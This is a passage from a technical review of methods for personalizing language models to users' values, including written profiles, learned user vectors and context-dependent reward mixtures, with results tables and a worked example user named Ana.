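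On DICES, eight shared profiles also predicted better than a separate profile for each person. The search picked the shared profiles for their accuracy, while the encoder wrote the personal ones without feedback on whether they improved predictions, so better personal profiles must be possible.

### Training the writer

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the writer that feedback. Their method, Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), starts with a small language model that reads a few of a user's past choices and writes a short summary z, typically under 50 words. A reward model then reads the summary with each request and scores the answers. If the user actually preferred answer A to answer B, the summary earns the reward

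$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,A,z) - r(x,B,z)\big)$$

A summary's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the user's real choice. The reward is −0.11 if that probability was 90% and −0.69 if it was 50%. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward summaries more likely, without anyone having to define a good summary in advance. Training alternates between the two models, so the reward model learns to use the latest summaries while the writer model learns to produce summaries that improve the reward model's predictions.

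Nam and colleagues first tested PLUS on artificial users. In two datasets, each user chose answers according to certain qualities, such as helpfulness or honesty. In a third, the reward models were trained on users who liked cats or dogs and tested on users who liked rabbits or birds. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

| What the reward model gets | Two qualities | Four qualities | New pets |
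|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Bradley-Terry) | 58.1 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| A learned vector (VPL) | 58.4 | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| The user's past choices | 59.6 | 57.2 | 72.5 |
| A summary from an untrained writer | 59.9 | 56.9 | 85.8 |
| A PLUS summary | 69.4 | 62.1 | 93.7 |
| The user's true preference in words | 69.1 | 70.6 | 100 |

With two qualities, PLUS did as well as a reward model given the user's true preference. With four, it closed about half the gap. The untrained summarizer often focused on the wrong preference. For one user in the pet dataset, its summary described a taste for short, factual information, although the relevant preference was between cats and dogs. The trained summarizer's version instead described a preference for information about cats, not dogs.

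Real people's choices were harder to predict. On PRISM, PLUS predicted 62.9% of known users' choices in new conversations, compared with 59.8% for Bradley-Terry and 60.4% for VPL. The test used only about 1,000 comparisons, so these small gaps could partly be due to chance. For users who weren't in the training data, PLUS fell to 59.7%, while Bradley-Terry reached 62.9% without using any information about them. Nam and colleagues attribute this to too little data for such varied users. For new users, the summary may therefore be worse than no personalization.

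They also gave PLUS summaries to OpenAI's larger models without further training. For new users, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer rose from 65.9% to 72.1%, but GPT-4.1's stayed at about 74%. An automatic judge scored GPT-4o's answers higher with a summary than without one 72% of the time. This is weak evidence that people would like the personalized answers, because the judge was a reward model given users' survey answers about what they want from an assistant, and a model of this kind predicted only 62.3% of new users' real choices.

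### What the text leaves to its reader

A profile's meaning depends entirely on how the model reading it interprets it. Chen and colleagues show that the prediction loss in their method has two parts: the uncertainty about the user's choice that would remain even if a model interpreted the profile perfectly, and the error of the actual model.

Any model can read a text summary, but the benefit may not carry over from one model to another, because a summary and the model that reads it can depend closely on each other. In PLUS, a 3-billion-parameter reward model reached only 59.3% on the two-quality dataset when it trained on summaries written by GPT-4o. The same reward model reached 69.9% when it trained together with a much smaller model that wrote the summaries. Liu and colleagues found that their summaries improved results by 0.76% to 8.70%, depending on the task and the model that read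 them.

Words are also vague about how strongly someone holds a value. If Ana "cares a lot" about her father, one model may predict that she will choose the more caring answer 88% of the time and another 98%. Adding numbers to the profile might help. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses scored profiles from 959 Americans who completed the PVQ, although a model may follow a profile better when it lists a few relevant values instead of all nineteen. Numbers also help only if the model can interpret them, and the untrained model in the MAESTRO experiments barely responded to instructions such as "80% harmless".

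Inferred profiles may also give reasons that the annotator didn't have. Two people may call the same comment hateful, one out of concern for its target and the other out of dislike for bad manners. Their matching ratings don't show the encoder which reason applies, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that it may choose one arbitrarily. One of their two DICES group profiles includes both sensitivity to unintended harm and a priority on intention over impact. The profile predicts ratings well, but it would confuse anyone who looked for their own values in it. Other inferred profiles contain almost no information about the annotator. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reproduces one that describes an annotator as choosing "contradiction" when two statements have opposing meanings, which is just the definition of the label.

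Asking users to check their profiles doesn't fully solve this. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendations in which people's sense of how well a profile represented them was only weakly related to how well it predicted their tastes. An edit can also make predictions worse, such as when Ana deletes a line about ambition because she wishes she were less ambitious. Sorensen compares such editing to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's idea of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. On this view, a profile should describe the values Ana endorses on reflection, and predicting her next choice matters less. A designer has to decide which purpose the profile serves, because an edit can help one and harm the other.

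Finally, unlike weight vectors, written profiles have no distance or average until a model converts them into another form. Sorensen and colleagues compare profiles by the answers the decoder predicts from them. This requires one prediction per profile for each question, so comparing 100 profiles took 7,700 predictions on OpinionQA's 77 questions and would take about 3 million on ValuePrism's 31,000. The result also depends on the questions, since two profiles that differ only on honesty will look identical if no question involves it.

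### Ana in 57 words

Ana's four facts fit in a short paragraph:

> Ana cares intensely about both her family and her career. She puts achievement first at work and care first in family matters. When a question involves both, show her what each option would sacrifice. She won't trade honesty for anything. She likes moderately blunt answers that name problems plainly, without padding or harshness.

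A written profile can include details that no switch or single weighted sum of scores for care, achievement, honesty and bluntness could hold. But a model given the profile may not act on it, even if its response mentions the profile. In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, the assistant tells a user that it is considering "the importance you place on safety", which doesn't show that its advice changed.

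Better evidence comes from changing the profile and checking whether the answers change in the right way. In a version of this test, Sorensen and colleagues picked profiles that led to very different predictions and asked Gemini to match each profile to its prediction. Gemini was right 80% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the decoder's predictions usually followed the plain meaning of the text, at least when the profiles differed sharply. Testing Ana's profile would require smaller edits, changing one fact at a time.

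A tester could replace the profile's first sentence with one saying that Ana values care and achievement only mildly. The model should then become less confident that she will choose an answer that is better on care and equal on achievement. If its confidence stays the same, it has failed to distinguish strong commitment from mild concern. Among the three answers about the job abroad, the model should also favor the compromise more strongly under the original profile than under the edited one.

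Testing whether a model follows Ana's rule about honesty requires raising the stakes. The tester offers a misleading answer with a small benefit, then keeps increasing the benefit until it is enormous. A model that follows the rule rejects the misleading answer every time. If it accepts at some point, it has treated "won't trade" as a large weight, which a large enough benefit can outweigh.

To check the two contexts, the tester can present the same conflict between care and achievement as a question about overtime and then as one about a family visit. The preferred answer should change with the setting, but change less or not at all once the tester deletes the profile's sentences about work and family. If it still changes as much, the model may be assuming that everyone has these priorities.

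Testing whether a model follows a written preference for "moderately blunt" advice requires at least three versions of the same advice, ranging from heavily padded to harsh. The middle version should score highest, and changing "moderately" to "very" should shift the highest score toward the harsh end. With only two versions, a model that always prefers blunter advice could pass by luck.

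## Values as a learned user vector

A learned user vector represents each user as a list of numbers, one for each of a few dimensions along which people differ. The system finds these dimensions from the recorded choices of many people, so nobody has to put values into words, as switches, weights and written profiles require.

The main attraction of a learned user vector is that nobody has to specify the dimensions in advance. *PAL* criticizes methods in which a designer picks the axes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because people's preferences are more complex than those axes can capture. Few designers would list "moderately blunt" as an objective, but a model could learn that preference from users' choices if many of them pick the middle answer over both the padded and the harsh one.

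Learned dimensions also save new users work, because the system learns the dimensions once from a large group and then estimates only a handful of numbers for each newcomer. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that training a separate reward model for each user took about 25 times as much of that user's data to reach the same performance.

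### An encoder and a hidden vector

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which much of the later work builds on. A language model turns each of a user's past comparisons into a list of numbers. An encoder combines these lists into a normal distribution over a hidden vector z, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. A reward model then uses a z drawn from that distribution to score a new answer for that user.

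Developers train the encoder and the reward model together to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\big[\log P(A\succ B\mid x,z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_u$ is the set of comparisons from user u, $q$ is the encoder's bell curve, and A is the answer the user chose over B. The first term is high when a z drawn from the curve makes the user's choices probable. The second term, scaled by β, penalizes moving the curve away from $p(z)$, a standard bell curve centered on zero. Without this penalty, the encoder could put every training user at an isolated point, and the reward model would learn nothing about the space between them, where a new user might fall.

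With VPL, a new user answers two to eight questions. Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, some of whom always chose the more helpful answer and others the more honest one. They removed the comparisons on which all types of user agreed, so a shared reward model could hardly beat guessing. With the small model GPT-2, the shared model predicted 50% of choices correctly and VPL predicted 75%. With four types of user, the figures were 53% and 61%.

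The bell curve also shows how much the system has yet to learn about someone, which helps it pick informative questions. In simulated robot tasks, VPL needed half as many answers to reach the same performance when it chose questions this way.

### A weighted sum of learned rewards

Reward factorization gives each user's reward a simpler form:

$$r(x,y,u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

This is the weighted sum that designers use with named objectives, except that training finds the base rewards $\phi_k$. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, starts with a large table of recorded choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition finds the few patterns that best reproduce these choices. Training then adjusts the weights and the base rewards together to make the choices as probable as possible. Without the decomposition as a starting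 point, the results varied a lot between training runs.

The table works only if many people judge the same pairs, and most datasets lack this overlap. PRISM participants each had their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to supply 50 judgments per prompt.

For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed and the system fits only the weights, which is a standard logistic regression with a single best solution. This takes 10 to 20 answers from the user. After each answer, the system next asks the user to compare the pair of responses for which it can predict the user's choice least reliably, given the remaining uncertainty in the weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked better than 40 random ones. On PRISM, with 40 answers per user, using more than about six base rewards brought little improvement.

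Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the same formula but require a user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1. LoRe can reuse an existing reward model by replacing the layer that produces a single score with one that produces K scores. Its training loss averages over each user's comparisons first, so users who supplied more comparisons don't count for more.

### A mixture of typical users

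*PAL* places users by mixing K prototypes, each of which is a typical user's ideal point:

$$a_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k,\qquad w_{u,k}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}=1$$

Training learns the prototypes $p_k$, and a new user again needs only weights. Before the first answer, the system can start from the average of all known users. In one version, the ideal point also changes with the request. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of the weighted-sum formula.

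Mixing prototypes can misplace someone like Ana. Suppose a simplified space has two readable coordinates, care and achievement, and two prototypes with ideals at (10, 0) and (0, 10). Their midpoint, (5, 5), describes a person who wants a medium amount of each. If Ana is placed there, the compromise answer about the job abroad, at (4, 4), ranks above the two one-sided answers, but it also ranks above an answer at (9, 9), which she would much prefer. Only a further prototype near (10, 10) would fix this, and training will produce one only if enough people in the data are like her.

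*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses prototypes to combine judgments across users. It sorts users into clusters and averages the scores it generates for a user with those it generates for similar people. Together with averaging several scoring attempts for the same user, this improved the system's results by about 3%.

### Win rates with simulated and real users

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF, VPL and PAL on 84 simulated users. Each user had two traits, such as a preference for long answers. A language model playing the user chose between a personalized answer and an ordinary one, and the table shows how often it chose the personalized one.

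| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

On PRISM, PReF won 77% of comparisons after five answers and 80% after ten, while participants' own written instructions won 62%. That comparison is biased toward PReF, because language models both made the choices it learned from and judged the results.

The test with real people is more convincing. Twenty-eight volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 pairs. The other 15 paired an answer from GPT-4o with a version of it adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval, 57% to 77%). The base rewards came from the simulated users, whose traits included length and formality, so the result mostly concerns style. Some of the gain may also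 come from changes that nearly everyone liked, which can't be ruled out because no volunteer saw an answer adapted to somebody else.

### When the vector carries no information

VPL's training can end in posterior collapse, where the encoder outputs the standard bell curve for every user. z then no longer distinguishes users, and the model learns one reward for an average user. Collapse brings the penalty to zero, and it reduces accuracy only slightly when the text of the answers already predicts most choices and a few noisy comparisons contain little information about the person.

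Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this collapse in VPL. On data with four types of user, no coordinate of z had a mean that changed noticeably from user to user, in any of the six combinations of model size and β they tried. Collapse may also explain why VPL barely improved on a shared model in some of the tests of PLUS, the method that trains a summarizer. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, also saw VPL collapse in simulated control tasks.

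Kim and Kim's remedy uses an imaginary opposite for each user, who makes the reverse choice in every comparison. In a collapsed model, the encoder gives both the same curve. In a working one, they noticed, the opposite's mean is roughly the user's mean with its sign reversed, while the variance stays the same. They therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards this mirror image:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

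The vectors μ and ℓ hold the means and the logarithms of the variances, and η sets how much the variances count. The first part equals 1 when the two means coincide, as they do if the encoder ignores the choices, and 0 when the means point in exactly opposite directions. The full method, SPL, also allows distributions more complex than a bell curve and gives z more weight when it holds a clear signal.

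The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly. In the pet data, two types of user disagree only about cats and dogs.

| Data | Model size | Shared model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 3 billion | 57.5 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Pets | 8 billion | 60.7 | 75.3 | 100 |
| Two types | 3 billion | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| Two types | 8 billion | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Four types | 3 billion | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
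| Four types | 8 billion | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

SPL never collapsed in these tests and added less than 2% to the training time. In the rows for two types, about 90% of VPL's coordinates varied between users, yet VPL predicted no better than the shared model, so a vector can differ between users without helping to predict their choices. The shared model scored 62%, so the two types must often have agreed in this version of the data, which left less for any user vector to add than in Poddar and colleagues' filtered version.

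### Axes without fixed meanings

Even a vector that predicts well is hard to read. For any invertible matrix R,

$$w^\top\phi=w^\top R^{-1}R\,\phi=\big(R^{-\top}w\big)^\top\big(R\,\phi\big)$$

The new weights $R^{-\top}w$ and the new base rewards $R\phi$ give every answer the same score as the old ones. They therefore predict the same choices, so more data can't show which version is right.

Suppose a training run produces two base rewards, one for care and one for achievement. Ana's weights are (1, 1), and those of a user who values only care are (1, 0). A second run could instead produce one base reward for care plus achievement and one for care minus achievement. Ana's weights would then be (1, 0), and the other user's would be (0.5, 0.5). Anyone who read the weights the same way in both runs would wrongly conclude that Ana now values only care and that the other user now values care and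 achievement equally.

PReF penalizes large weights during training, which fixes their overall scale but still allows rotations. VPL also allows rotations, because rotating a standard normal distribution leaves it unchanged. LoRe's constraints rule out many changes of basis but not all, since more extreme base rewards can compensate for more equal weights.

A designer can pick one set of axes by convention and then label them. Shenfeld and colleagues ordered the axes by how much of the variation each explained, then had GPT-4 label each one from the answers that scored highest and lowest on it. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", close to the traits they had built into their simulated users. That is encouraging, but the dimensions of real people's values may not match any short label. The order also depends on who is in the data, so adding users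 can rotate the axes. Freedman (2026), who uses the same kind of factorization in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, accepts that learned base rewards aren't inherently interpretable.

### Recording a dislike

LoRe's weights look easier to interpret because they are shares of a whole, but they can't be negative. If a base reward rises with formality, the lowest weight LoRe can give a user who dislikes formal answers is zero, which means indifference. LoRe can represent this dislike only if training has also produced a base reward for casual answers. PReF doesn't need that second base reward, because it can give formality a weight of −1. And because LoRe's weights sum to 1, a user's reward gap between two answers can't exceed the largest gap in any base reward, so unusually strong preferences look milder than they are.

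Freedman drops LoRe's restriction so that some users can have negative weights where others have positive ones. This matters for values as well as style. Among her simulated annotators, a typical 16th-century traditionalist has a weight of −1.0 on equality, and a typical 21st-century progressive has −0.6 on purity. Kalra and colleagues keep weights positive but store each learned direction and its reverse, so a user who dislikes something can have a positive weight on the reverse.

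### How sure the system is

PReF, LoRe and PAL store a single point for each user, whether it rests on three answers or thirty. Lee and colleagues store a bell curve instead. Their method, variational reward factorization (VRF), turns each comparison into its own bell curve and combines them so that the more certain ones count for more. If $v_i$ is the variance from comparison i, the user's variance $v_u$ follows from

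$$\frac{1}{v_u}=\sum_i\frac{1}{v_i}$$

Four equally informative comparisons therefore give a curve half as wide as a single comparison does. The system also keeps a bell curve for each base reward. These curves are the same for all users, and the system gives more weight to the base rewards whose curves are closest to the user's.

VRF then makes its predictions more cautious when the base rewards disagree:

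$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

Here m is the weighted average of the reward gaps and s² is their variance around that average. If m is 2 and all the base rewards agree, the predicted probability is 88%. If s² is 4, it drops to 78%.

Such caution should make the predicted probabilities more trustworthy, and it did on PRISM, where their average difference from actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points with a shared model to 2.7 with VRF. However, the difference rose slightly in one of two settings of a dataset of summaries.

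Lee and colleagues also tested all the main methods on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users. The table shows accuracy when the users' preferences differed most.

| Method | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% |

For new users, all four older methods did worse than no personalization. PReF's drop suggests that it fitted its training users too closely. On PRISM, where real people made the choices, the differences were small: for new users, VRF got 61.6%, PAL 60.8%, the shared model 60.2%, LoRe 59.7% and VPL 58.8%. PAL came last by far in Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison but was the best of the older methods for new users here, and in both papers the researchers' own method came first. The rankings therefore depend heavily on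 the data and on who runs the test.

Another problem with VRF's bell curve is that it widens both when a user has given few answers and when their answers vary. One PRISM user had given only three answers, all consistent, and another had given ten that were spread over five base rewards. Lee and colleagues measured high uncertainty for both, at 0.75 and 0.56. The first user needs more questions, but the second may simply have varied preferences. Someone firmly committed to both care and achievement could also have a wide curve.

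### Which users the system has to learn from

The variety of people from whom base rewards are learned limits how good those rewards can be. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* gives a theorem about how much variety is enough. The theorem applies to a fixed set of users who share base rewards, and it assumes that each user's best answer to a request beats the next best by a clear margin.

The reasoning starts from a mistake in the base rewards. If they are off by a vector g for some answer, a user with weights w gets a score that is off by w · g. Averaged over users, the squared error is

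$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(w_u\cdot g)^2\big]=g^\top\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u w_u^\top\big]\,g$$

If this is zero, nobody's choices reveal the mistake. The diversity condition requires the users' weights to cover every direction in which a mistake could change somebody's best answer. It holds whenever the matrix in the middle has full rank, which requires at least as many users as base rewards, with weights that point in different directions.

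The theorem concerns regret, the total amount by which the system's answers fall short of the best answer for each user. When the diversity condition holds, a simple learner that refits its estimates after every choice and acts on them has bounded regret, however long it runs. When the condition fails, the worst-case regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. For data collected in advance, the paper proves that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. That proof uses the margin and some technical assumptions but not the diversity condition, so the case for diversity rests on the result for learning during use.

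Base rewards that work for the training users can fail for new ones. Suppose every training user gives care and achievement equal weight, and the system scores one answer a point too high on care and a point too low on achievement. The two errors cancel for all of them, so their choices can't reveal the mistake, and it doesn't affect the advice they get. A new user who values only care gets the full error. The theorem covers a fixed set of users, so this example goes beyond it, but serving new users is the main reason to learn base rewards. Freedman's plan for keeping up with changing values has the same weakness. She refits people's weights and keeps the base rewards fixed. This takes little computation, but it can't capture a change in a direction that the original users never showed.

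### Ana in six numbers

Suppose Ana answers 15 questions and the system stores the numbers 0.9, −1.4, 0.2, 1.7, −0.3 and 0.6. These numbers could capture more about her than a vector of named weights does. If their size is not restricted, they can show that she cares strongly about both family and career, while someone who cares only mildly about both would get smaller numbers. With few answers, though, PReF's penalty on large weights would make Ana's preferences seem weaker than they are.

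A learned vector can also represent Ana's taste for moderate bluntness. Each base reward is the output of a neural network, so it can peak at a middle level without a designer adding a squared term. The network also takes the request as input, so one base reward could favor achievement in questions about work and care in questions about family, and a single fixed weight on it would give Ana both priorities. This works only if enough training users share her pattern. If it is rare, her vector will average her two sets of priorities. Zhang and colleagues object to fixed preference models with the example of a user who wants brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation.

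Her rule about honesty is harder to capture, since a weighted sum of learned rewards can still favor a lie if the benefit is large enough. VPL's reward model isn't limited to sums, but it could learn the rule only from comparisons in which a lie offers a large benefit, and ordinary questions rarely produce such comparisons.

Ana can't check any of this by looking at the six numbers. None of them stands for honesty or her father, and another training run might give her six different numbers that predict the same choices. She can't correct them either. She could delete a line about ambition from a written profile, but here ambition may be spread over all six numbers, and changing one would alter other preferences too.

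The system could instead show her new pairs of answers with its guess about which she would choose. This would reveal wrong guesses, but not correct guesses made for the wrong reason. If the honest answer in every pair was also the less flattering one, the system could guess right each time even if it had learned only that she dislikes flattery.

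## Values as a mixture that depends on the situation

Ana's six numbers carry the same weights into every request, whether she asks about overtime, a visit to her father or a recipe. A context-dependent mixture lets the request change the weights, so in the weighted-sum formula they depend on the request x as well as on the user u:

$$r(x,y,u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x,u)\,r_k(x,y)$$

The components can be reward models, whole language models or named values. Engineers usually call the part that sets the weights a router or a gate.

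### Why the request should decide

A preference can be true of a person without being relevant to a particular answer. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether assistants notice this, using 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the assistant should apply the preference in only one of them. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. The assistant should suggest hand-poured coffee if the user's wristband has plenty of credit, but coffee from the self-serve urn if the credit covers only that. When the credit covered only the urn, Claude Opus 5 advised skipping it and getting coffee at another shop later.

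All eight models tested usually used the preference in both situations, doing so in 71% to 92% of pairs. They answered both situations appropriately in only 4% to 18%. They did better when they could choose among four prewritten replies, getting 24% to 66% of pairs right. The grading of the free answers was strict. The language model that graded them counted even implicit reliance on a preference as use, and Lu and colleagues excluded answers that offered one option for each situation.

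Models can often identify when a preference doesn't apply, but still use it in their answers. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, first asked models only to label each stored preference as one to apply or suppress. On one benchmark, Google's Gemma-4-31B correctly labeled 99% of the preferences it should suppress. When it wrote answers instead, a judge rated the presence of those same preferences at 9.44 out of 10. Asking for the labels and the answer together didn't solve the problem, because the need to answer changed the labels. A small Ministral model correctly suppressed 84% of unsuitable preferences when it only labeled them, but 19% when it also wrote the answer. This is a good argument for judging relevance in a separate step before the model starts writing.

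That benchmark's paper, *BenchPreS* (2026), reports that models tend to give all of a user's preferences more or less weight together instead of selecting among them. Selection can be a matter of degree. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes memories that an assistant should ignore, those that may support an answer, and those that should dominate it. For example, an assistant should ignore a user's taste for Sichuan food when asked about the weather and may consider it when ordering dinner, but a user's vegetarian diet should decide what the assistant orders.

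These studies mostly concern everyday preferences. The profile test by Ghate and colleagues suggests that the same holds for values, because its best model did much better when given only the relevant value statements than when given all 200.

### Mixing experts word by word

An early form of the idea mixed whole language models. Personalized Soups averages its experts' parameters once for each user, so the proportions stay the same whatever the user asks. *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) argues that this averaging can dilute a preference. Suppose a user wants a humorous, harmless and nontechnical poem about tulips. The humor expert could probably write it alone, because tulips are neither dangerous nor technical, and averaging in the other two experts only makes the poem less funny.

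Their system keeps the experts separate and mixes their predictions for each token, which is a word or part of a word:

$$P(\text{next token})=\sum_{i} \alpha_i(\text{request, text so far, preferences})\;P_i(\text{next token})$$

Here $P_i$ is expert i's prediction, and a small control model resets the weights α before every token. With GPT-4 as the judge, the system won 62% of decided comparisons on average against four other methods, while Personalized Soups won 56%. The system roughly tied with a single large model trained on every combination of preferences. It has to run every expert for every token, so the computation it needs grows with the number of experts.

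### Reward heads and a router

The user in that system still picks from a list of named preferences. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, learn the components from pooled choices instead. They add several small scoring layers, called heads, to an existing reward model. A router reads the request x and gives each head a weight $f_k(x)$, and the weights sum to 1. The predicted choice is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

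$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,A)-r_k(x,B)\big)$$

The formal and casual answers from the start of this report have a reward gap of +2 on the formal head and −2 on the casual head. If the user requests a cover letter and the router gives the formal head a weight of 0.9, the model predicts an 80% chance that the user will pick the formal answer. If the user requests a text to a friend and the weights are reversed, the prediction falls to 20%. A single score for each answer could also produce these two predictions, but it couldn't represent the two tastes separately for later use.

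Training adjusts the heads and the router together to make the recorded choices probable, and a penalty discourages the router from giving one head all the weight. Training doesn't use information about which choices came from the same person, so the system still can't distinguish a group split evenly between opposite tastes from a group that is indifferent, unless the split differs between kinds of request.

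In a second stage, the router also reads a description of the context, such as an instruction that the user wants a clear explanation. After each choice, the Hedge algorithm, a standard method for weighing experts by their track record, gives more weight to the heads that predicted it:

$$f_k^{\text{new}}\;\propto\; f_k\, p_k^{\,1/\tau}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that head k gave to the user's actual choice, and a larger τ makes the weights change less. Suppose two heads have equal weights, and Ana picks an answer to which one head gave 88% and the other 12%. With τ at 1, the new weights are 0.88 and 0.12. With τ at 0.5, they are 0.98 and 0.02. The router then learns to produce these weights from the request and context alone, so it can weight the heads before the user has chosen an answer. The heads don't change, which is why 50 examples with context were enough for each attribute.

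The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred answer on two datasets. RPR pairs each comparison with a stated criterion, such as humor or scientific rigor.

| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo, with the context stated | 78.3% | 82.2% |

On RPR, having several heads accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement, and the router adds the rest. The router could still improve, since picking the best head for each criterion with hindsight gave an average accuracy of 92%.

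These results provide little evidence about people's values, because the disagreements in both datasets are between rating criteria, and the context given to the router specifies which criterion applies. Shen, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that real users often leave their intentions unstated. Unless the context describes the user, the mixture also adapts only to the situation, and everyone who sends the same request gets the same weights.

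### A lasting persona and a passing episode

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to adapt to both a user's lasting preferences and the current situation. A language model turns each of the user's past choices into a list of numbers, which the system replaces with the closest entry in a codebook shared by all users. Choices from different situations can lead to the same entry. For example, a person who wants a direct answer about work and another who wants one about shopping may both value efficiency. The user's entries represent their lasting preferences, and a second model uses them together with the current request, or episode, to predict what the user wants now.

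One user can have several entries, so Ana's choices at work and in family matters could lead to different entries. Which entry is relevant depends on the request. Like the numbers in a user vector, the entries have no names.

EpiPersona's benefit was clearest when a new request differed most from a user's past ones. Compared with more familiar requests, its accuracy fell by 4 percentage points, while two methods that describe the user in text fell by 18 and 14 points. Overall gains were smaller. On PRISM, the version of EpiPersona that scores answers predicted 60.2% of unseen users' choices with a 3-billion-parameter model and 58.5% with an 8-billion-parameter one. VPL, which uses a learned user vector, predicted about 58% with both, so the two methods practically tied with the larger model.

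### Selecting two of nineteen values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, select among values that people can read. They start with a user's 19 centred PVQ scores $u_v$, which are positive for the values that the user rates above their own average. For each request, a language model acting as a relevance classifier gives every value a score $r_v$ of 1 if it is central, 0.5 if it is partly involved, and 0 if it is irrelevant. The system multiplies the two:

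$$s_v=u_v\times r_v$$

It then passes the two values with the highest products to the model that writes the answer. The prompt includes their names and definitions, a statement that the user strongly values them, and an instruction to give a recommendation consistent with them. It also lists, as lower priorities, up to two relevant values that the user rates below average. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used only two values partly because steering a model toward more at once diluted the effect of each.

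In some conditions, they also changed the model itself. They trained one small add-on module per value on about 137 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair expressing the value and the other not, and switched on the modules for the two selected values. In another condition, they added a direction for each selected value to the model's activations, as in the experiments on the circle inside language models.

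The test used 1,501 first-person requests for advice written by language models. Each was built around a conflict between two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle. In one, someone has won a six-month residency to document street vendors but also helps elderly neighbors and a sister with newborn twins. Other language models checked that both sides were defensible. Real requests of this kind are rare. Among 10,000 opening messages to chatbots, a classifier found 92 that asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved such a conflict.

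The researchers used the PVQ answers of 959 Americans to pick 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible. They then generated advice for each profile on 132 requests held out from training. A second language model rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each value. The main measure is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's own scores, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the two are unrelated. Another model rated the logic of the advice from 1 to 5.

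| What personalizes the answer | Rank correlation, Llama-3.1-8B | Judged logic, Llama-3.1-8B | Rank correlation, Qwen3-8B | Rank correlation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 0.354 |
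| Selected values and added activations | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.543 | not tested |
| Selected values and fine-tuning | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | not tested |

Age, gender, party and ethnicity added practically nothing. Selected values worked better than the full profile on all three models, even though the full profile contains more information. In the residency example, the user put achievement and self-direction first. The ordinary model and the one given demographics recommended staying home, while every version given the user's values recommended the residency.

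In a further experiment, the researchers removed the list of lower priorities from the prompt. The correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, almost the same as the full profile's 0.292, though this test used half as many answers. Naming a user's two most important relevant values therefore seems to achieve little unless the prompt also lists which values have lower priority. That list also depends on relevance, so the result still supports selecting values by relevance, but to show the contrast between higher and lower priorities rather than only the user's top values.

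### How much readers noticed

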